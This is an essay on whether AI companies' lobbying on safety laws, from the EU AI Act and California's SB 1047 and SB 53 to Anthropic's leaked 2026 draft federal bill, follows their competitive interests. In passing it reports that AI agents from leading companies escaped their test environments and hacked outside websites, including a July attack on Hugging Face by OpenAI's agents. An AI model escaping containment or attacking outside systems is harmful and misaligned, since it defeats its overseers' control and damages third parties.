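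Puller models this as a game in four steps. The regulator announces a standard, the firms invest in ways to meet it more cheaply, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete for customers. Because the regulator can't commit to its first standard, it sets a tougher one when an invention succeeds. The inventor has to meet the tougher standard too, which discourages investment, and Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But the tougher standard also raises rivals' costs, which encourages investment.

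In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist invests nothing in cleaner technology because it has no rivals to burden, and regulation achieves 83% of the possible gain in welfare. With two similar firms, each invests because its rival might otherwise do so alone and bring about a tougher standard that burdens it. Although their motive is selfish, regulation then achieves 99% of the possible gain. Competition may suffer when the firms are less alike. If the rival's basic compliance cost is about two and a half to three times the leader's, the leader invests heavily to bring about a standard that drives the rival out. The regulator in the model accepts this because the cleaner technology is worth more than the lost competition. These results depend on the numbers Puller chose, and he does not test statistically whether real firms behave this way.

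His clearest real example is the oil company Unocal. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator research suggesting that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's formula, and Unocal revealed the patent in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

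Unocal's secrecy suggests that the best test of whether a firm is setting an example sincerely is whether it wants others to use its methods. A strategic firm hides or patents them, because it loses its advantage if rivals can copy them. If the rival in the example above could copy the first firm's method and also comply for 2 per unit, each firm would earn 374, and the first firm would have been better off doing nothing. In Puller's model, investment likewise falls to zero once rivals can copy 80% of a firm's technology.

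On this test, Anthropic looks more like a sincere firm. It publishes safety research, and some competitors have introduced classifiers similar to its own. According to an essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies adopt it too. The evidence would be stronger if it covered the most expensive engineering, which is harder to copy than a policy document.

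It also matters whether a firm asks for rules it can't yet meet cheaply. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, which it says it already does. Sincere and strategic firms might both ask for that. But Anthropic also recommends that the industry protect against theft by very capable attackers, at a level it doesn't promise to reach alone. If it lobbied for a law requiring that level soon, over-compliance couldn't explain why, because Anthropic would have to catch up too.

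Some proposals would deliberately reward developers for exceeding safety requirements. An article from Liccardo's congressional office suggests that the government act as a referee, deciding which AI products are safest and letting those set the standard for everyone else. Developers would then have a commercial reason to be the safest, and to choose safety measures that their rivals couldn't copy. The government could require the winner to share its methods, but by Puller's reasoning this would also reduce the reward for inventing them.

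## Do developers' positions on legislation follow their competitive interests?

If competitive interest decides how AI companies lobby, their positions should be predictable from their businesses. A developer that wants to raise its rivals' costs would support duties that it already meets and they don't, especially duties that a rival's product can't meet at all. One that only wants to keep its own costs down would oppose expensive duties even if they hurt its rivals more. Both motives are selfish, but Sacks accuses Anthropic only of raising rivals' costs.

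| Date | Measure | In favour | Against, or seeking to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Strict EU duties for general-purpose AI | | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| May–June 2023 | A US agency to license powerful models | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google |
| July–August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta; Anthropic before the amendments |
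| May–June 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Google, Meta and Microsoft, reportedly, through lobbyists | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta |
| August–September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked for other ways to comply |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as signed | OpenAI, Anthropic | |
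| April 2026 | Illinois's SB 3444, limiting developers' liability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Summer 2026 | Outside testing of frontier models before release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | |

Two of these measures, the ten-year ban and SB 3444, would have reduced developers' obligations. A company missing from a row may still have lobbied in private or left the lobbying to a trade group.

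### Licences in America, lighter duties in Europe

Licensing keeps out anyone who can't get a licence, so the market leader should favour it most. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* identified OpenAI as the leader in mid-2023 and warned regulators to watch for lobbying designed to deter new competitors. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* calls this proposal the centrepiece of his testimony. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, called for licensing later the same month.

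Google doesn't fit the prediction. Its best model was nearly as capable as OpenAI's, and it could have afforded any licence. But in June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it would rather have existing regulators oversee AI, with a central agency to advise them.

OpenAI opposed strict rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, which it should have welcomed if it wanted to burden smaller developers. Some early drafts treated such AI as inherently "high risk". European Commission documents obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) show that in September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company asked them to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The European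 Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the changes can't be credited to OpenAI alone. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. This would save a developer money at its customers' expense, but its rivals would save too, so the lobbying looks like an attempt by a company to keep its own costs down rather than to burden rivals.

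Perrigo contrasts the paper with Altman's public calls for regulation. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, and its models improved a great deal in between. But the month he testified, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He soon took this back.

Two years later the EU invited developers to sign a code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and France's Mistral signed the whole code. All three publish model weights, which gives them less control over how people use their models, so one would have expected them all to refuse.

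### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the most useful case, because most of the companies had to respond to the same detailed bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for catastrophic abilities, follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer for 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed.

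OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had safety frameworks similar to the plan the bill required, and they kept the weights of their best models private. If they wanted to raise their rivals' costs, all three should have supported the bill, and Meta should have opposed it.

Meta fought California's AI bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), it argued that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible for everything other people did with them. But Google opposed the bill too, claiming that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no big technology company publicly supported it.

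OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, in a letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. OpenAI's point about federal expertise is reasonable, but the three federal bills it said it supported would have backed a government testing institute, shared research computing and AI education without requiring OpenAI to do anything.

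Elon Musk supported SB 1047, calling the decision a "tough call" and citing the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI was a well-funded latecomer that had not yet published a safety framework, so the bill would have meant more new work for it than for OpenAI. His support could still have been selfish, since a company that is behind may hope that a law will slow the leaders, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. But if he had opposed the bill, people would have said that latecomers dislike barriers to entry. Since self-interest explains either choice equally well, his support can't count as a successful prediction of that explanation.

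Anthropic neither fully supported nor fully opposed SB 1047, though people often describe it as having done one or the other. In July 2024, it told the State Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). Legislators made many of them. In August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and still had concerns about the audits, the attorney general's powers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

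The changes Anthropic requested are better evidence of its motives than its overall position on the bill. It asked legislators to abolish the planned regulator, and to limit enforcement before any harm occurred mostly to whether developers published their safety plans, followed them and described them honestly. It wanted developers to have 15 days to report incidents, and cloud companies to have no duty to check their customers' identities. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would have had a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the model's original cost, whichever was greater. These changes would have lowered costs for Anthropic's rivals as well as for Anthropic, whereas a company trying to burden its competitors would have left most of the original provisions in place.

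Two of Anthropic's requests fit the accusation better. It wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. That standard suits Anthropic, which published the first such plan. It also asked legislators to delete a rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, arguing that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which was largely true. But Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon and Google, which also invest in it, and may get terms that a startup couldn't. Deleting the rule would have protected any such advantage.

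Public letters don't capture all lobbying. Transformer reports that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a trade group that did. Members may not agree with everything their trade group does, but a company can benefit from the group's opposition without having to defend it in public.

### From the ten-year ban to calls for national rules

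In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A developer that hoped to use state laws against its rivals would have opposed the ban, and developers that wanted low costs would have supported it. Anthropic opposed it, while lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to pass it. These positions fit both predictions, but that proves little about the developers' motives, because senators, who had no AI competitors to burden, voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposed ban.

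CNA reported that Amodei had instead proposed a national standard requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they test for dangers and reduce them. Anthropic's main rivals already had similar policies, so the standard would have cost them very little. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way, but it doesn't identify any competitor that couldn't afford to publish a testing policy. It has a better argument against leaving the matter to the states. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, who favours a national transparency law, told the magazine that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome, and Anthropic would bear that burden too.

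OpenAI's position on regulation changed considerably after 2023. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by joining federal testing agreements or signing the European code. It welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December, after the governor and legislators had agreed to bring the Act closer to California's law. A company that only wanted to limit its own costs would have taken much the same positions.

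OpenAI and Anthropic then disagreed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, and its interest in avoiding lawsuits easily explains why. Anthropic had the same interest but lobbied against the bill.

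Perhaps Anthropic thought its models were less likely than its rivals' to cause a catastrophe, in which case liability would cost its rivals more. But Google could survive a judgment of several billion dollars far more easily than Anthropic could. Opposing the bill was also consistent with Anthropic's 2024 request that California make developers share liability for catastrophes. That consistency is some evidence of sincerity, though a company can also pursue a profitable strategy consistently.

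Events in the summer of 2026 best fit the prediction that leading developers will want barriers to entry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published similar proposals within five weeks of one another. All three called for outsiders to test frontier models before release and for a body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. Their companies already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, but Axios expects startups and open-source developers to find certification much harder.

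The proposals differed in who would be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency with immediate power to block a release. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews at first. Leading companies could most easily shape Hassabis's version to suit themselves, since they would pay for it and supply much of its expertise. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it. Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", although his company was asking for something stricter.

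In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, a position close to the one it held in 2023. Competition alone doesn't explain these reversals well, because the advantage of keeping out newcomers didn't vanish in 2025 and return in 2026. The political climate and the evidence of danger did change. By the time OpenAI made its statement, AI agents from leading companies had escaped their test environments and hacked outside websites.

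Critics disagree about what the companies stood to gain. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook claims that the two companies are building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers. If he is right, they could gain from talking about safety even if no law passes. However, he gives no figures, and calling their own products dangerous might just as easily scare investors away.

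In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a safety advocacy group, suspects that the talk is a way to reduce public pressure for action. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that agency and want to choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for one of the organisations they might choose. On this view, the companies are trying to avoid strict rules, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

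### What the opponents have at stake

If positions follow competitive interests, investors in startups and open-weight models would be expected to oppose safety laws that might affect either. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener. The firm disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and was a leading backer of open-source developers. It argued that the bill would help big technology companies, which have "armies of lawyers", at the expense of startups that have to hire outside counsel. The letter did not mention that the firm also owned part of OpenAI, as Transformer reported. Y Combinator, a startup incubator that organised a letter against the bill from more than 130 founders, owned part of OpenAI too. Both firms had campaigned as defenders of small companies.

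A company's stake in a bill doesn't make its arguments wrong, but some of Andreessen Horowitz's arguments were wrong. The firm argued that the $100 million threshold wouldn't protect startups because many had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a startup that has raised more than $100 million may not spend that much on any single model.

The letter also said that at least three existing models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4) exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that limit applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and these models exceeded it only if all of their original training was counted. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, which very few startups would spend on fine-tuning. The firm had a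 stronger case when it complained that the bill set no minimum for some other kinds of modification.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) also asked Wiener to change the bill so that it wouldn't harm open-source developers, though they supported the aim of responsible AI development. Hugging Face had money at stake because its business hosts open models. But EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and a non-profit foundation owns Mozilla. The concern about open models is therefore not only a commercial excuse, though non-profits have interests too.

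Berkeley professor Ion Stoica co-founded Databricks, an AI company built on open-source software. He told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese open models had still overtaken American ones by the middle of 2025.

Meta's investment in open weights predicts its conduct on AI regulation much better than its size does. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why a company like his might welcome regulation, saying that larger companies have the resources to follow more rules, while smaller ones may struggle. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* quotes the remark twice as a warning about AI laws. But Meta later opposed SB 1047 and refused the European code. The article also mentions that in mid-2026 Meta was the only major American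 developer without an agreement to share its models with the federal government for review.

Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so one would expect it to oppose anything that slows the building of new models. As expected, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump in September 2026 that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could pace themselves. But Nvidia would have had the same interest whether or not the alarm was justified.

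### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that Anthropic and OpenAI each increased their lobbying spending from under $300,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but it also lobbies on many matters besides AI, such as children's safety and privacy. More of the money directed at AI laws specifically has gone to elections than to lobbying.

| Recipient | Main donors | Amount | What it campaigns for |
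|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | About $25 million from the firm and $25 million from the couple in 2025 | A light national framework in place of state laws |
| Meta's own political committees | Meta | About $65 million committed by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Safety and transparency rules; no preemption without strong federal standards |

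The figures for Leading the Future come from its federal filings. Public First Action, a non-profit, doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced its donation to the group.

The donors have taken the sides that their companies' interests would suggest, but OpenAI's public position complicates this. In late 2025 it welcomed the RAISE Act while Leading the Future, a committee Brockman donated to, was campaigning against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the act. Brockman gave his money as an individual, and OpenAI isn't responsible for how the committee spends it. But his fortune depends on OpenAI's success, so his donations are evidence about the company's interests beyond its official statements.

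California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws, although opponents of such state laws had given or promised about $115 million, nearly six times Anthropic's $20 million. Under the auction model of Salop and colleagues, in which legislators sell laws to the highest bidder, the opponents should have been winning. But the model leaves out voters, and the laws had wide public support.

The amounts spent are also far too large to be explained by the cost of the laws in question. Suppose a state safety law costs each of Anthropic's four American rivals $1 million a year. Together they would pay $4 million, and Anthropic could hope to capture only a small part of that in extra profit, so a $20 million donation made for that purpose would be a bad investment. Spending $50 million to avoid a cost of $1 million a year would be a bad investment for the other side too. Both sides must have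 larger stakes in mind, such as stricter future laws, liability for disasters or control of federal policy. Anthropic might also be paying for its reputation with customers and employees, or acting on its stated beliefs.

### How much the pattern can prove

Developers' positions on legislation more often fit a wish to keep their own costs down than a wish to raise their rivals' costs. The first motive fits the lobbying in Europe, the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047, and OpenAI's support for limits on liability. The second fits best where a company made a proposal of its own, as Altman did in 2023 and all three leaders did in 2026. A company that calls for a licensing agency, for example, spends nothing until somebody writes the bill, and it can still oppose the bill after seeing the details.

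Anthropic is the main exception, because it endorsed a binding state law before the law passed and opposed a bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits. Either sincere concern about AI or a strategy of burdening competitors would explain both decisions, though the actual costs of the state laws suggest that such a strategy would gain Anthropic little.

Six companies are too few for a more exact test, particularly when Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Google owns part of Anthropic. The bills also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one provision. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California's legislators dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability provisions, and added a revenue threshold. Anthropic moved from hesitation over the first bill to support for the second, but any of these changes might have been the reason.

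Requests for amendments are better evidence because each one concerns a single provision, so one can check whose costs it would change. The strongest evidence would be a request that made a law harder on the company making it and easier on its rivals. Anthropic's proposal to exempt companies with low revenue from SB 53 comes fairly close.

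## Who would have been burdened by Anthropic's draft federal bill?

In 2026 Anthropic, which had previously commented on other people's bills, drafted its own. Anthropic chose whom the draft would cover and what it would require, so the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wants than its earlier requests for amendments.

### The June framework

The bill grew out of Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for binding regulation of frontier AI. He explained that Anthropic had backed only transparency laws until then because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could foresee the risks clearly enough, and an early law might have required pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers had become undeniable, above all in cybersecurity.

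He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The testers would be either a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers, and with protections against political favouritism.

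Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a company only if it trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds would avoid both weaknesses of California's revenue test, because they would cover well-funded laboratories without customers and ignore income from other businesses. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the framework.

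### The bill that leaked

Politico published the draft bill on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the same as the European threshold for systemic risk.

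Most of the bill's duties resemble those in the state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports, which would go to the Commerce Department. Developers would also have to maintain a security programme and submit to regular reviews by independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay the evaluators themselves, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

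*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the closest published reading of the draft. Together with the other reports, it shows that Anthropic asked Congress for less in October than it had proposed in June.

| | June essay and framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects | Private firms that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
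| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of the four areas | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Who can block it | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Stay unless Congress matches the framework | Give way on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

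The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim reports that the draft is also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

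### Would it have swept in startups?

David Sacks attacked the threshold the day after the leak. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei again asked Congress for legislation. The Korean opinion piece *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*, published by OhmyNews, sides with Sacks and quotes his claim that a startup or other business that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

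Sacks is probably right that 10^25 operations is no longer the frontier. He puts the leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, so there are few published estimates to check this against. Meta gave a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). None of these is a 2026 model, but the trend makes 10^27 plausible. The draft's threshold is about half the estimate for GPT-4, which is now more than three years old.

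A threshold of 10^27 operations may be too high, because some of the leading models might fall just below it. But at the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, so whether a threshold that low would hurt startups depends on the rest of the definition.

Who the bill would have burdened depends most on whether the draft keeps the framework's test of AI revenue or research spending, and whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to count the compute used to train the original.

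| | Only the company's own compute counts | The original model's compute counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or research-spending test kept | Large developers that have trained a model above 10^25 | Also large AI companies that merely adapt such a model |
| No such test | Also startups that spend about $14 million on a training run | Also any business that adapts such a model, however cheaply |

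Sacks is right about startups only if the draft has no such test, and right about fine-tuning only if the draft also counts the original model's compute. If both conditions hold, his alarm would be justified, because a company that spent $20,000 adapting Llama might have to pay $1 million for an outside evaluation. If the draft keeps the test, a startup that trained models of 10^25 operations would need about seventy such runs a year before its computing bill alone reached $1 billion. The most exposed companies would then be successful software firms, such as a maker of coding tools that earns $600 million a year and builds on an open-weight model.

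The evidence suggests the narrowest coverage, though not conclusively. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, and Alex Bores, who dislikes the bill, agrees that it closely matches them. Baker Botts reports that it borrows language from California's laws, and SB 53 counts only the compute that a company has used or intends to use itself. Sacks's "presumably" suggests that he was inferring the rule on fine-tuning, since a critic who had found a clause covering fine-tuners would have had good reason to quote it. However, Baker Botts attributes the revenue and spending test to the framework and doesn't repeat it among the draft's provisions.

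If Anthropic did keep the test, the low compute threshold would mainly burden companies like itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell cheaper models alongside their best ones, and some of the cheaper ones probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. Fewer of these would need evaluating if the threshold were 10^26. The other companies affected by the lower threshold would be those with large AI businesses whose biggest models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train.

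If Anthropic dropped it, the company could gain roughly as Salop and Scheffman describe for a large firm with many small competitors. EconoTimes cites Sacks's argument that small, focused models put pressure on closed developers because they are cheaper and faster. A $1 million evaluation would add about 7% to the computing cost of a run at the threshold, but only 0.07% to a run of 10^27. Some small developers would give up, and some of their customers would move to Claude. The gain would be limited because other customers would switch to existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones whose makers an American court can't easily reach.

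### The critics who wanted a stronger bill

Much of the criticism came from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. They compared the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*, mainly because it gives the government almost no power to write further rules and much less power to shut a model down in an emergency. Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on automated AI research.

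Mowshowitz was harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, writing that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. He admitted that he hadn't had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. He pointed out that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of leaving it in use.

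Anthropic has an obvious reason to fear the executive branch. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Kahn puts its annualized revenue in May at $47 billion. If the suspended models brought in a third of that, a three-week suspension would put about $900 million in sales at risk, though some customers would have made do with older models. The cost of writing safety frameworks is trivial by comparison. Bullock also thought that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit these powers if they didn't trust the President to use them responsibly.

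Anthropic therefore probably had most at stake in the blocking clause. But the clause doesn't raise anyone else's costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta would get the same protection, as would developers of open-weight models, who would find it hardest to obey an order to withdraw a model. A developer trying to burden its rivals would have made it easy to block models and counted on its own to pass.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long post, which Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through point by point. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had turned the framework into legislative language because congressional offices asked what it would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He addressed four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold.

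On preemption, he said that Anthropic still wanted Congress to override state laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut its models down. He also said that the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz welcomed the clarification but thought that the draft fell far short of a very strong standard.

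Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful test, though not one so strict that nobody could use the power. He added that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have prevented what happened in June, which Kahn describes as a restriction on foreign access. Cimino compared the procedure to the urgent orders that courts can issue over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike an ordinary danger such as a workplace accident, might be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

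Cimino's third point was that Anthropic had taken the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from California law, but that it was probably time to look at it again. Mowshowitz wants the threshold lowered and cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has come near those figures. A judge could still block a model that was about to cause such harm, but the Commerce Department would have to prove the danger without a precedent to cite.

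### Two accusations that don't fit together

Sacks and Mowshowitz both think the draft serves Anthropic's business, but Sacks says it would burden too many companies and Mowshowitz says it would restrain the biggest ones too little. One bill could do both if it required a lot of paperwork from startups and was lenient with the leading developers, though weak enforcement would help startups too.

The conflict is clearest in outside evaluation, because it is probably the most expensive duty in the draft. If startups have to pay for it, Sacks's argument about cost applies fully. But Bullock worries that unlicensed evaluators will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If Bullock is right, the audits will cost startups little, and Sacks's objection will be much weaker. Licensing the evaluators, as Bullock wants, would make the audits more trustworthy but also more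 expensive.

Sacks and Mowshowitz also want opposite changes to the blocking clause. In August, Sacks warned that a regulator would "create long queues" of models waiting for approval, as Kahn reported. The published accounts of the draft describe no approval stage, only a court order that the government can seek. Mowshowitz's proposal to take models down first would bring the bill closer to what Sacks fears. Sacks has long complained about a patchwork of state laws, so he has reason to like the preemption that Mowshowitz calls unacceptable.

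On coverage, though, a single amendment could satisfy both Sacks and Mowshowitz. Sacks said that some of the ideas might be reasonable if Congress confined them to true frontier companies, and Mowshowitz's objections are about how strict the duties are, not how many companies bear them. If Sacks meant what he wrote, a bill with licensed evaluators and a usable blocking power that covered only six or seven companies would meet both men's main objections.

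### Amodei's defence

Two months before the leak, Amodei wrote on X, in reply to the investor Gavin Baker, that Anthropic tries very hard to design its proposals so that they disadvantage frontier companies, itself included, and help smaller competitors. He gave four examples. The draft is a useful check on them because he didn't choose it to make his case.

His first example was SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. This is overstated, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have the law's basic reporting duties. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it referred more cautiously to "exemptions for startups and smaller companies". The draft follows the same approach if it keeps the revenue and spending test. It could even burden challengers less than SB 53 does, because a company below the test would have no federal duties, and preemption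 might remove its state duties. Without the test, the draft would burden them much more, since its compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's.

The second example, SB 1047, exempted developers whose models cost less than $100 million to train. Amodei noted that Anthropic had been ambivalent about the bill and had objected that its threshold was too low. Training a model at the draft's threshold costs about a seventh of $100 million. Unless a revenue or spending test also applies, Anthropic was asking Congress in 2026 to cover models far cheaper than those it had wanted California to exempt in 2024.

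Amodei also cited Anthropic's recommendation to the White House and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that frontier models face more rigorous tests than the models behind them. This would help challengers most directly, because a company's tests would become stricter only as it caught up. The reported draft has only one compute threshold, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model trained with 10^25 operations would be tested less rigorously than one trained with 10^27.

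His last example was a letter on pacing, under which the very best models would slow down while others caught up. The draft has no such provision. Cimino said this was because these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could put them into law.

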